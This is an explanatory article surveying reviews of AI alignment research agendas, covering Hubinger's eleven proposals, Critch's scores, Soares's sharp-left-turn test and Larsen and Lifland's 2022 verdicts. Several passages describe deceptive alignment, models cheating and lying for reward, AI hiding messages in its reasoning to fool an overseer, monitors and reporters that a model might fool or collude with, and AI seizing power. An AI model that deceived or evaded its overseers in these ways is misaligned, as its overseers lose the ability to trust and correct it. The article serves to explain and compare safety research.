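# Surveys that rate the prospects of every AI alignment research agenda

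## What these surveys are and who writes them

Surveys of AI alignment research agendas are long public documents in which one or a few people review the field's lines of work one at a time. Most are posts on the web forums LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. The writer usually explains who pursues each line of work and how it could make advanced AI safer, and often adds why it might fail. The genre goes back to 2016, when the field was small enough for one person to try to cover a year's output alone. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, roughly 100 people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model in 2018, and about six times as many did by 2025.

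### Four terms and one example

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. The word describes the system's aims, not its competence or morals. An aligned system may be too stupid to carry out its task, and, as Transformer points out, a system that runs a huge phishing campaign for a scammer is aligned with the scammer.

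The standard way to align a chatbot is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns from these marks to predict which answers people will like, and training then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. They can do so for a short poem, but a rater with an hour to review a security audit of a hundred thousand lines of code can judge only whether the audit looks thorough, so training rewards audits for looking thorough.

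A method that works on present systems is scalable if it would still work on systems more capable than the people using it. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems, thought in 2023 that human feedback would not scale. In a statement quoted in Transformer, they argued that present techniques rely on human supervision and that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us".

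Researchers also disagree on the separate question of how well present systems are doing. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed to him pretty well aligned, but that he remained very worried about future ones. Paul Christiano, who co-invented training on human feedback, was gloomier about the models already in use in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He now holds that this training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. Models changed a good deal between the two statements, so the two views may not conflict. Hubinger's position is more useful for reading a survey, because it shows that someone can be pleased with a method's results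 today and still rate its scalability as poor.

A research agenda is a line of work that shares a method or an aim, and it often spans several teams and papers. Arb Research, which produces the yearly shallow reviews, treats an agenda as an abstraction with a "messy many-to-many relation" to papers and organisations. Sometimes an agenda is held together only by a circle of people around a leader. Anthropic's work on circuits, the small sub-networks inside a model that perform a particular computation, is a very coherent agenda. Human feedback falls under what the reviews call "iterative alignment", an enormous agenda with no leader, whose members mostly don't think of themselves as having an agenda.

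The last of the four terms is theory of change, which means the chain of steps by which an agenda's success should make advanced AI safer. For human feedback, the steps are roughly that people reward good behaviour, the model learns what they wanted and not merely what they rewarded, and the lesson holds as models grow more capable. Few people in the companies' training teams write this down, so *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* attributes a theory of change to them. It is a list of assumptions, including that dangerous capabilities are harder to get than alignment, that a model can't easily deceive people on its first try, and that tuning a model for what people want also removes what they don't want. Listing the assumptions lets a reader doubt one of them without rejecting the whole agenda.

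The later surveys also cover more than alignment in the strict sense. Gavin Leech, who started the shallow reviews, wanted the 2023 edition to be about alignment alone, until people pointed out that this would exclude most of the work. The lists therefore include evals and AI control, neither of which changes what a model is trying to do. Evals are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. AI control is research on getting useful work out of a model even if it is trying to subvert the safety measures around it.

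### From Larks to the shallow reviews

The first surveys were about where to give money. In 2016 a writer who goes by the name Larks posted the *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* (2016), followed by a new review every year up to 2021. Larks compared what each organisation had produced that year with its budget, much as a securities analyst would. The intended readers were donors who had already settled on AI risk, and the *2017 AI Risk Literature Review* (2017) makes no comparison with other causes. It does consider whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written a paper anyway, a test that few people other than donors would think to apply. If they would have, a donation to its authors achieved little. Other people also found the reviews useful from the start. One reader thanked Larks for the 2016 edition, saying it was useful to anyone who wanted an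 overview of the papers from two leading institutes. Larks has since described the yearly reviews as a lot of rather painful work, with little sign of how many people they helped.

Researchers with strong views wrote two surveys in 2020. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* evaluates eleven complete plans on the same criteria. Andrew Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* scores whole areas of research out of ten for how much they would help humanity survive.

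Neel Nanda's *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* followed in 2021. Nanda, who now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, had spent some months trying to get into the field and found it confusing. He sorted the research by the motives behind it to help others in the same position.

In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, which goes through other researchers' plans one by one and argues that they miss the hard parts of alignment. Later that year Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland published *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, the survey that people still cite most for its verdicts. They complained that no good source explained who was doing what and why, and set out to write one in about 75 hours. Larsen wrote roughly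 85% of it, mostly while he was a trainee in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. The survey also covers the agenda of John Wentworth, his mentor there.

Larsen and Lifland expected to make mistakes and cited Cunningham's Law, the joke that the quickest way to get a right answer on the internet is to post a wrong one. The approach worked to some extent. They rewrote parts of the entry on the Center for AI Safety after one of its employees commented, and added a correction to another entry after someone from the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote in.

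Leech, who posts on LessWrong as technicalities, published *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* in late 2023. He compiled it because nobody can "optimise an allocation of resources" without knowing how people and money are currently distributed. He thought the existing maps were mostly too old to guide anyone, and there was no common knowledge of which agendas people had abandoned, or why. He said that, unlike Larks, he did not mainly aim to direct donations. He had in mind readers who wonder what became of an exciting idea they heard about at a conference, or how many people work on some problem. He called the review "shallow" to warn readers that little time went into each entry.

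Leech ended the first edition with a promise to return in five years, but the next edition came out a year later. Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* records a $5,000 grant for the update. Its team of five (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024) widened the intended readership. They wanted to show new researchers their options and the standing critiques of each, policy people whom to ask for the real information, and funders what already had money and how much, although they admitted that this last part had proved hard.

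*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third edition, drops the tally of public funding and no longer lists funders among its intended readers. It aims instead to produce "stylised facts, forests out of trees" and to keep track of things that didn't pan out. Arb Research counts about 800 links in it, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The same team estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year, so most of the increase must come from a more thorough search, and the link counts are a poor guide to the field's growth.

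No 2026 edition had come out by the first days of December 2026, but it is not yet late, since the 2025 edition covers work up to 30 November 2025 and so cannot have appeared much before December. There may never be another annual edition, because one of the team said in the comments under the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* that they were thinking of making it "real-time rather than annual". Governments and their advisers have also started to publish lists, such as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), but these set out what researchers ought to work on, whereas the community surveys start from what people are already doing.

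Most people who write these surveys are either newcomers and generalists or experienced alignment researchers. Nanda had only recently entered the field, Larsen was still a trainee, and the shallow reviewers state that they "are not specialists in almost any of it". Hubinger, Critch and Soares had been doing alignment research for years. Newcomers and generalists are more likely to misdescribe an agenda, while experienced researchers are more likely to judge every agenda against their own. Funding is a smaller concern. Leech took no funding for the 2023 edition of the shallow review and disclosed even minor ties to several groups in the field. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) paid for the 2025 edition and also funds many of the agendas it lists. This conflict of interest is mild because the reviews don't grade anyone.

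### Index, opinion and score

A survey of agendas can contain an index of who is working on what, reasoned opinions on whether an agenda will succeed, and scores that turn those opinions into numbers or ranks. Readers often confuse the three, partly because several of the surveys mix them.

| Survey | What it goes through | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Larks, 2016–2021 | Organisations and their papers of the year | Index and opinion, ending in a choice of donations |
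| Hubinger, 2020 | Eleven complete proposals | Opinion, by fixed criteria |
| Critch, 2020 | Areas of research | Opinion and scores |
| Nanda, 2021 | Schools of thought | Index, ordered by motive |
| Soares, 2022 | Other researchers' plans | Opinion |
| Larsen and Lifland, 2022 | 24 groups and projects | Index and opinion |
| Shallow reviews, 2023–2025 | Research agendas | Index |

The most common mistake is to read an index of research agendas as praise for them. One commenter told Leech's team not to do the 2024 review at all, because its length fools people into thinking that the field has made a lot of progress. The team went ahead, but *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* warns near the top that "activity is not the same as progress" and adds a little further down, "We don't comment on quality." A large headcount isn't a high rating either. That edition lists more than 1,000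 full-time equivalents, the reviews' unit for how many people work on an agenda, for iterative alignment, and more than 100 for mechanistic interpretability, which works out from a network's internals what it computes. But it labels iterative alignment "optimistic-case", meaning that it helps if alignment turns out to be fairly easy.

Compiling an index still takes judgement, because somebody has to decide which papers belong together and which agenda a team is really pursuing. Leech conceded in 2023 that even a list of links is "plenty subjective". The later editions add labels, such as the one for optimistic cases, which give the team's guesses about what an agenda would help with if it succeeded. Although these labels look like ratings, they don't estimate how likely an agenda is to succeed.

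The opinions in these surveys are also easy to misread. Larsen and Lifland describe theirs as "independent impressions", meaning what each of them concludes from his own reasoning before accounting for what other informed people think. They add that their all-things-considered views are significantly more uncertain, so quoting one of their verdicts as their best estimate makes it sound firmer than they intended. An opinion can also depend on a premise that the reader doesn't share. In an early edition, Larks called MIRI's work a long-shot bet on its particular view of the strategic landscape, and basically irreplaceable if that view was right. A donor who rejected MIRI's view could agree with Larks's assessment and still give elsewhere.

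Forming opinions of this kind takes much more work than compiling an index, which may be why the shallow reviews leave such opinions out. In *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, an admirer calls the summary of a whole year's research heroic and says that drawing theses and advice for donors from it is far harder. In 2025, Arb Research published the list and Leech's editorial, which had grown to about 6,000 words, as separate documents.

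Scores are the rarest of the three. Larks had budgets and publication lists but reported having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and weighed the groups subjectively. Critch did put numbers on his judgements, which lets readers compare two areas quickly, but they have to go back to his prose to find out which step in the theory of change he doubted. *The Guardrail*, a newer example, is a free website that collects safety papers every day, sorts them with a language model and publishes a weekly top ten by significance and novelty. It ranks individual papers, and several high rankings for one agenda would be little evidence of whether the agenda scales.

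## Rating proposals against fixed criteria

Supporters of an agenda tend to describe it in their own terms, which makes agendas hard to compare. Evan Hubinger, Andrew Critch and Nate Soares each dealt with this by choosing a test and applying it to many agendas. The three tests are very different, and an agenda can do well on one and badly on another.

### Hubinger's four criteria

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, evaluated complete plans, each with a way to train a powerful system and a way to keep its goals in check. He thought earlier writing on these plans had focused on the choice of training objective and neglected whether the trained system would pursue it. His criteria cover both the objective and whether the system would pursue it, and whether anyone would want to use the plan.

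Outer alignment is about the objective. A plan is outer aligned if people would like the model that perfect training would produce, one that really tries to get the highest possible reward. Rewarding security audits that look thorough fails here, because a model pursuing that reward would aim only for the appearance of thoroughness.

Inner alignment is about whether training produces a model that pursues the objective. A model can score well while pursuing a different goal that happened to coincide with the objective in training. In the hardest case, deceptive alignment, a system with other goals behaves well in training because it expects its developers to change it otherwise, so its good behaviour is no evidence about its goals.

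Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train a system this way without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger included both because a plan to do nothing would be perfectly safe but would not reduce the risk. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which assesses one later approach, uses the same two criteria but calls the first "implementation competitiveness". It says a plan fails if it is significantly harder to carry out than the alternatives, or if other AI systems would easily outcompete the result.

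### Debate, criterion by criterion

In AI safety via debate, developers train a model to win arguments against a copy of itself in front of a human judge. In Hubinger's version, each copy can cross-examine earlier versions of the other. It can also use transparency tools, which examine a network's internals, to inspect the other copy and show the judge anything suspicious.

Outer alignment depends on whether honest answers win debates. Alice goes first and can defend any answer, so after enough training Alice will defend whichever answer is most likely to win. If that is usually the honest and helpful one, developers can ask Alice a question and use the answer it defends. Hubinger calls whether this holds a very open question. Some true answers may be harder to defend than false ones, perhaps because the arguments for them are more complicated, and training would then favour the false ones.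 Cross-examination might help.

Inner alignment depends on how well the debaters monitor each other. Alice can win by showing the judge evidence of bad intentions in Bob's internals, so training should in principle teach both copies to look for such evidence. Hubinger saw two obstacles. First, Bob has to defend the second most promising answer, which means arguing for things it doesn't believe, so developers would need a rule that permits this but excludes deceptive alignment. A model that cared only about the current debate might satisfy such a rule, though that property could be hard to enforce. Second, debaters need practice at catching deception, which seems to require the deceptive models that developers are trying not to create.

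Debate has encouraging precedents for training competitiveness. A model learns to debate by playing against itself, and developers had already used self-play to train very strong players of Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft. But those games need no human judge, and relying on one greatly reduces the amount of training data. Developers could train another model to predict the judge's decisions, but this would raise new worries about what the debaters learn to exploit.

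Debate looks strongest on performance competitiveness because of a proof that arbitrarily strong debaters, with cross-examination, can convince a judge of the right answer to any problem in NEXP. This holds even if the judge's working time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. NEXP includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long, too long for such a judge to read in full. Two of the other plans can reach NP, the class of problems with short, checkable proofs. Hubinger warns that the difference may matter little in practice, since no real model is arbitrarily strong.

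### The criterion that stays open

Few of Hubinger's 44 assessments are a plain pass or fail. Most depend on a condition, and for inner alignment the condition is nearly always the same. Six of the plans, including debate, rely on using transparency tools to spot a model with dangerous goals. The other five use relaxed adversarial training, in which an overseer estimates how likely the model is to do something catastrophic, and the model is trained to lower that estimate.

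Hubinger compares the two approaches on the same base plan, in which a model learns to imitate a person who has the model's help. Occasional checks may come too late, since a model that has already become deceptive may hide it. Constant pressure could keep deception from arising, but it might instead produce models that pass because their internals have become hard to read. To avoid these problems, he most often suggests verifying a simpler property that rules out deception, such as myopia, where a model chooses its output by a fixed standard and ignores the consequences. Even then, someone has to be able to tell that the model is myopic. Larsen and Lifland later concluded that all eleven plans rely on interpretability to deal with deception.

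Outer alignment is nearly as unsettled, but a plan may still work without it. Microscope AI is a plan to train a model purely to predict data, use transparency tools to find out what it has learned, and leave the decisions to people. Hubinger thinks it is probably not outer aligned, because a perfect predictor might contain a deceptive optimiser, a process inside the model that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. But the plan also has developers halt training if they find any optimisation inside the model, and the flawed objective does no harm if they can detect that optimisation in time. The four criteria are therefore less independent than they look in a table.

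Hubinger's overview covers only plans for building advanced AI with current machine learning, so it doesn't rate a global agreement not to build advanced AI or a search for a different kind of AI. He also asks readers to treat his descriptions, including the one of debate with transparency tools, as versions he chose for analysis, which the proposals' inventors might not endorse.

### Critch's scores

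Critch rated whole research areas, whereas Hubinger had rated plans. His ratings were for students and established researchers thinking of changing field. He had formed his views over two years of work on a longer report with David Krueger. That report relates 29 research directions to existential risk, according to *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020), an announcement by CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Critch worked.

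In the shorter survey, Critch scores ten research areas out of ten on three scales. Helpfulness is how much new results in the area would reduce the risk of human extinction or something as bad. It accounts for everyone who might use the results, including people who would use them harmfully. Educational value is how much a researcher who cares about that risk would learn by working in the area. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks the world needs, and he estimates it for 2015, 2020 and 2030. He calls all the scores "entirely subjective".

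| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
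| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Readers of the Alignment Forum would have expected nearly the opposite order at the top and bottom. Preference learning, the field that produced training on human feedback, shares last place. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they decide, was MIRI's speciality, and it gets 3 for helpfulness. Computational social choice (algorithms for making group decisions) and accountability (holding people and institutions responsible for what their AI systems do) rank near the top, though few alignment researchers worked on either.

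The ranking follows from Critch's view that alignment and survival are different problems. Alignment, as he uses the term, concerns one system and the person or institution it serves. He expects the worst dangers to come from interactions among many systems and institutions, so a world where every AI system obeys its owner could still go badly wrong. Progress on alignment may even make things worse, since it lets companies release powerful systems sooner and leaves governments less time to agree on treaties. He applies the same reasoning to preference learning, which he thought would most likely be used to model consumers well enough to sell them things.

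Critch wants technical research to help with what he calls governance demands, meaning social and political pressure on companies to make AI do or avoid certain things. A company can easily dismiss a demand that nobody knows how to meet. If researchers have already published a way to meet it, the demand looks reasonable and can become law or professional practice. This is why Critch rates accountability so highly. A drug company must be certified before it develops synthetic viruses and must accept outside audits, while in 2020 a technology company could build a potentially dangerous system in a private lab under almost no mandatory rules. Interpretability gets its 8 partly for a similar reason, since institutions that can see into one another's systems can more easily reach agreements about them.

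Agent foundations shows why he rated helpfulness and educational value separately. He thinks understanding agents well is important because people will probably create a very large number of them. If an operation such as handing a task to an AI system happens a million times, being 55% sure that none ends in disaster requires being about 99.99994% sure of each. But people can also misuse a better theory of agents, for example to manipulate the public, so he doesn't think an arbitrary new result helps much. He still gives the area his highest mark for educational value because he thinks it does the best job of questioning assumptions about existential safety that may be wrong.

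Critch apologised in the post to anyone his low marks might offend. The marks depend heavily on his assumption, discussed in the comments, that companies decide when to release a product mainly by how reliable it is. If so, better robustness research leads them to release the product sooner, with about the same reliability it would have had anyway. A commenter thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against speed and other qualities, in which case better methods would make released systems safer. The commenter also gave the usual argument for alignment research, that developers who can control what their systems try to do are less likely to build systems that competently do what nobody wants. Critch replied that he thought catastrophe was most likely to come from problems other than individual systems with the wrong goals.

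Critch's high marks also have a weakness. Another commenter argued that many demands for regulation are unjust or counterproductive, as when established firms capture the regulator and use it against newcomers. Critch replied that starting the process at all was valuable, but he agreed that safety researchers should work on legitimate demands.

### Soares's single test

Soares asks whether a plan deals with what he calls the sharp left turn, a point at which a system's abilities start to carry over to many new domains while its good behaviour doesn't. He usually compares this to evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors a sex drive, which spread their genes effectively until people became clever enough to invent birth control.

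He has two reasons for expecting abilities to generalize further than alignment. A system can learn something about how to achieve things from nearly everything it encounters, but very little of that shows it what its developers wanted. He also expects many of the gains in ability to come from outside training, just as people get much of what they can do from culture and textbooks. Developers can correct a system's goals at every step of training, but nothing corrects them while it gains abilities by other means.

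Vivek Hebbar, another researcher, had raised with Soares the natural objection that if developers had a perfect measure of what they wanted, each step of training would make the system both more capable and better aligned. They could then continue until it was both. Soares replies that this assumes all of the gains come from training. Most of his disagreements with other researchers stem from this point.

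Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, fails the test. ELK aims to train a second model to report what an AI system knows, so that developers find out as soon as the system begins to consider deceiving them. Soares sets aside whether this is practical. He says that after the turn, developers may not be able to train away whatever this reporter finds, because the new abilities didn't come from training. The reporter may also stop understanding the system, much as tools for decoding an animal's visual cortex might not work on abstract reasoning about topology. If it still understands the system, it must have gone through a similar turn itself, and developers need a reason to trust it.

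Eric Drexler proposes using AI as a collection of narrow services, none of which has its own goals about the future. Soares thinks such services would either be too weak to matter or contain a general intelligence, along with the whole alignment problem, and he classes the plan as an attempt to avoid the hard part. He responds much more warmly to John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, the conjecture that the world itself largely determines which concepts are useful. Understanding how this works might let people read an alien system's concepts and choose the ones it should pursue. Soares thinks Wentworth is probably wrong, but the proposal still passes his test because it is aimed at the problem he cares about and would help with it if it succeeded. He was sorry to hear that Wentworth was mostly working on something else.

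Soares wants more interpretability research, but thinks it would solve the hard problem only if the tools kept working on difficult concepts after the turn, the system had an architecture that people could aim, and people understood the system well enough to aim it. He doubts all three. He rates the proposal from Hubinger, who was at MIRI when he wrote his overview, no higher than the others. Soares understood Hubinger to hope for a training method that reliably produces capable and aligned systems, which developers would adopt because nobody wants a misaligned system. Soares answered that this assumes a solution and adds two further steps.

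Soares wrote most of these verdicts as replies to imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he was probably misunderstanding them in important ways. Christiano replied to the ELK passage in the comments. He read Soares as saying only that ELK might be unsolvable, or that a reporter would also have to follow knowledge the system picks up outside training, and neither point helped him see why Soares thought the problem was so hard. He accepted that someone might reasonably find his own centre's hopes too vague to engage with, and said much the same of Soares's arguments for pessimism. He said the centre does propose specific algorithms, and that he spends much of his time looking for the best arguments that they will fail.

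Christiano is right about the unreadable concepts, since ELK sets out to find a reporter that can read them. Learning outside training is a more serious difficulty. He treats it as one more requirement for the reporter, and neither man shows whether a reporter could meet it. Later that year, Larsen and Lifland thought ELK was one of the most promising approaches.

### What the tests can show

All three surveys cover interpretability, and their verdicts are compatible. All of Hubinger's plans need it or something like it. Critch gives it 8 out of 10, partly because it could help governments make treaties. Soares expects it to assist some better plan that doesn't exist yet. The three writers were mostly answering different questions rather than disagreeing about whether interpretability works.

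Hubinger's criteria are the best of the three for finding the gap in a plan. They also make it easier to notice when a change that fixes one problem worsens another. For instance, rewarding a model for answers that people approve of gives a richer training signal than having it imitate people, but also gives it an incentive to deceive them. The criteria don't show which gap matters most, though. A proof supports debate's performance, but there are serious doubts about its inner alignment. Hubinger's largest doubt about microscope AI is whether better-informed people could do enough of the work that others would want AI agents to do. A deceptive system could cause a catastrophe, while a safe system that does too little might only lose out to a rival's. Choosing between the two plans requires estimating how likely each failure is and how bad it would be, and Hubinger does neither.

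Critch's marks combine several considerations without showing how much weight each one gets. A reader who rejects his assumption about release dates should raise the mark for robustness, but the table doesn't show by how much. The marks are also nearly useless as a guide to scalability. Critch gives preference learning a 1 partly because he expects it to succeed at making products usable, and he might well give it the same mark if it worked perfectly on systems far more capable than people. A low scalability mark from another survey would mean something different, so averaging the two would make no sense.

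Soares's test bears directly on scalability. It also exposes plans that sound complete but don't address what happens when a system outgrows its training. The shallow reviews later adopted a looser form of the idea, labeling each agenda with the core problems it might help with. The weakness of a single test is that most of the verdicts depend on one premise. If a system's abilities come mainly from training, and developers can correct its goals as the abilities grow, then Soares's objections to Hebbar and Hubinger and much of his case against ELK fail together. His doubts about Drexler would partly survive, because narrow services might be too weak to matter in any case. A reader who thinks the sharp left turn only 30% likely should therefore treat his rejections mostly as one warning and decide how much weight to give it, rather than discount each rejection a little as if it were separate.

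## Larsen and Lifland's 2022 verdicts and the assumptions behind them

Larsen and Lifland reviewed 24 groups and projects in August 2022. Most of their verdicts follow from four assumptions: deep learning will lead to AGI, deception arises by default, AI improves very quickly once it nears human level, and people get only one attempt at alignment. Deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Soares stated the single premise that led him to reject most plans, while Larsen and Lifland mention their assumptions in passing. They often attach a probability, so a reader who disagrees with an assumption can work out which verdicts should change.

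Larsen gives an opinion in nearly every entry, and Lifland comments on 11 of the 24 groups. Their knowledge of the groups varies. Larsen writes that he hadn't finished Steven Byrnes's series on brain-like AI, and that he doesn't understand the research of Sam Bowman's lab at New York University well enough to comment. They revised the post until 9 October 2022. The DeepMind entry changed after Rohin Shah, who works there, left a comment, and Adam Gleave wrote the description of the Fund for Alignment Research, where he is a board member. Sometimes an opinion no longer fit the corrected description. Owen Cotton-Barratt explained that his Truthful AI project aims to make society better at solving hard problems, not to solve the hard part of alignment, but Larsen's opinion below this still begins by objecting that the root problem is deception.

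Larsen and Lifland give their independent impressions. As Michael Aird explains in *Independent impressions* (2021), these may draw on other people's reasons for a belief but not on the mere fact that they hold it. Larsen can therefore doubt Anthropic's interpretability work without deferring to Chris Olah, who leads it and knows far more about it than he does. This helps readers who combine several surveys, because nobody's reputation counts twice. But the impressions still reflect other people's arguments. Larsen accepts most of the case in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe, and says he benefited immensely from conversations with Wentworth. He also warns that many of the opinions have low resilience, so a little new evidence could change them.

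### Deep learning, and enough time

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the basis of the strategy that Stuart Russell, who leads CHAI, proposes in his book *Human Compatible*. It treats a person and an AI as players in a game who both want to maximise the person's reward. Only the person knows what that reward is, so the AI has a reason to defer and to accept correction. Larsen thinks this might make sense for AI that isn't based on deep learning, but he is about 95% confident that deep learning will scale to AGI. The hard part with a deep learning system is getting it to try to maximise the person's reward at all, and CIRL assumes that the system already does.

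Lifland is more than 80% confident in deep learning and reaches the same verdict. He also thinks Russell and others expect CIRL to help mainly if deep learning does not reach AGI. If he is right, CIRL's critics and supporters agree on when it would be useful and differ at most over how likely that case is.

Larsen raises the same objection to the work of Aligned AI, Stuart Armstrong's group. If every lion in a set of training photos stands in a desert and every husky in snow, a classifier could fit the photos by learning to tell apart either the animals or only the backgrounds. Armstrong wants to generate all the goals that fit the training data and then pick a safe one. Larsen likes this because it deals with situations unlike those in training, which he sees as one of the hard parts of alignment. But he doubts that it solves inner alignment, since writing down the right goal doesn't put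 it into a neural network.

Larsen's figure of 95% may overstate the case against CIRL. Elsewhere he gives about a 30% chance to AGI that works like a human brain, as opposed to "prosaic" AGI, which people would build with roughly present methods. The two figures are compatible if deep learning could reach AGI but another method might reach it first. In that case, his implied 70% for prosaic AGI might be the better number, because the relevant question for CIRL is how people build the first AGI. The verdict could still hold, because nobody knows how to give a brain-like AGI the right goal either.

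Larsen's verdict on infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when its beliefs are imprecise, also depends on time. Much of learning theory assumes that the true world is among the possibilities the learner considers, but an AI can't hold a complete model of a world that includes itself, since the model would have to contain a full copy of the AI's mind. Larsen credits Kosoy's theory with removing this assumption, and calls it by far the most promising direction if alignment requires a formal understanding of AI. But he gives this type of theory less than a 10% chance of connecting with deep learning in time, based on his median estimate of about ten years to AGI. He says he would be a lot more optimistic with longer. He says much the same about MIRI's agent foundations, which he thinks is wonderful work that probably won't connect with real systems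 soon enough.

### Deception by default

Larsen gave no probability for deceptive alignment, but he called a world where it isn't the default "unlikely". On this view, methods that act only on visible behaviour are unlikely to work. He thought Anthropic's training of a language model to be helpful, honest and harmless made present models less obviously misaligned but didn't help align AGI.

OpenAI planned to train models on human feedback and, once their answers became too hard for people to judge, to have other AI systems help with the judging. This was meant to produce an aligned AGI good enough to help researchers solve the rest of the problem. Larsen objects that nearly all of this concerns outer alignment, and he doesn't see how it gets around deception. He also dislikes relying on AI systems to keep other AI systems in check, which alignment researchers call a Godzilla strategy, after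 the film monster that people hope will defeat another monster.

Redwood Research used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave and training it on them. As a practice problem, Redwood tried to train a language model to reliably continue stories without anyone in them getting hurt. Larsen thought the technique could solve alignment if alignment is pretty easy, but he worried that it might only push the bad behaviour into some part of the model that the search doesn't reach. A powerful system could gain a lot by seizing power, so there would be strong pressure towards any remaining failures, even if the measured failure rate were one in a trillion.

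Tamera Lanham proposed having an AI reason in natural language, so that an overseer can read its reasoning and look for deception. This requires a trustworthy overseer and a model that doesn't hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Rewarding a model for results pushes it towards a private shorthand, because English isn't the most efficient language for reasoning, while training it to predict human text pulls it back towards English. Larsen thought the proposal was clear progress, because developers could use some reinforcement learning and still catch the deception it causes. But catching deception is only a small part of the problem, since developers must then train it away, and an overseer's reports give them little to train on. Wentworth had also pointed out that an AI that wanted the Earth for some other purpose might wipe people out as a side effect, without any deception in its reasoning.

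Larsen's most favorable verdict, on ELK, also depends on the deception premise. Christiano's reporter, a second model that reports what the first one knows, would be a very strong form of interpretability. Each training step changes a model only slightly, so the reporter could catch a model just starting to go wrong, and the next step could correct it. Larsen has serious doubts about this. A reporter may not be possible even in theory, and because people label its training data, it learns to report what they would believe. Training a model against the reporter's warnings also rewards the model for fooling the reporter, and a reporter capable enough to understand the model might cooperate with it. He still calls ELK one of the most promising approaches, because researchers can make progress on it and success would let them avoid deception. Someone who thinks deception is unlikely has less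 reason to rank ELK so high.

### A fast takeoff and one attempt

Beth Barnes, then at the Alignment Research Center, was building tests of whether language models could successfully seek power, so that companies would know when it was no longer safe to build larger ones. Larsen thinks there is about a 70% chance that capabilities will jump so fast that such tests wouldn't help. He has a similar objection to OpenAI's plan, which requires an early AGI to help design its successor before it can improve itself to superintelligence.

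Larsen doubts Encultured, the company that Critch co-founded to build an online game as a test environment, because he thinks people get only one attempt at aligning a powerful AI. The game is meant to test whether an AI can play without ruining the fun or taking over the game's world, as an aligned AI should. Larsen argues that by the time the core difficulties show up, the AI is already powerful enough to control the real world. People would therefore learn little about the failures that matter from the ones they can safely watch in a game. He allows that the game might be really helpful if takeoff is slow and the failures are obvious and easy to fix.

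These assumptions tend to be true or false together. If AI improves slowly, developers are more likely to catch a deceptive system while it is weak, and they get to try again. Larsen also thinks there is about an 80% chance that making the first AGI safe will add more than a year to its development. A developer would then need either a lead of more than a year or an agreement with its rivals, and a faster takeoff leaves less time to reach an agreement.

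### Interpretability and the value of delay

One of the best-known verdicts in the survey doesn't depend on any of the four assumptions. Larsen writes that Anthropic's interpretability work "won't scale up to AGI" because he thinks a model's size is the main reason it is hard to interpret. Anyone can test this claim, and he says an example of networks becoming easier to interpret as they grow would change his mind. He still thinks Anthropic's team is probably the best placed to find a new approach, and he is excited about Wentworth's search for modules inside neural networks as a route to methods that scale.

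Larsen would also rather Anthropic published less, for a separate reason: he thinks delaying AGI is valuable. He expects the number of people working on AI safety to keep growing exponentially until AGI arrives, so most of the research will happen just before it. If the yearly amount of research doubled every two years, a two-year delay would roughly double the total done before AGI. Publishing something that helps safety a little but brings AGI sooner therefore usually does more harm than good. For the same reason, he is negative about DeepMind as a company, though he likes its alignment team's work, and about OpenAI's overall effect. He also says that if people could make the world safe from AGI without using AI, safety researchers should probably all drop their current work and do that instead.

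He says this conclusion would change if AGI didn't come from present methods, or if alignment needed serial thought, meaning that one researcher could solve in ten years what ten researchers couldn't solve in one. In the second case, many newcomers joining in the last two years would help little, and early research would be worth more than he assumes.

### Two verdicts with one premise changed

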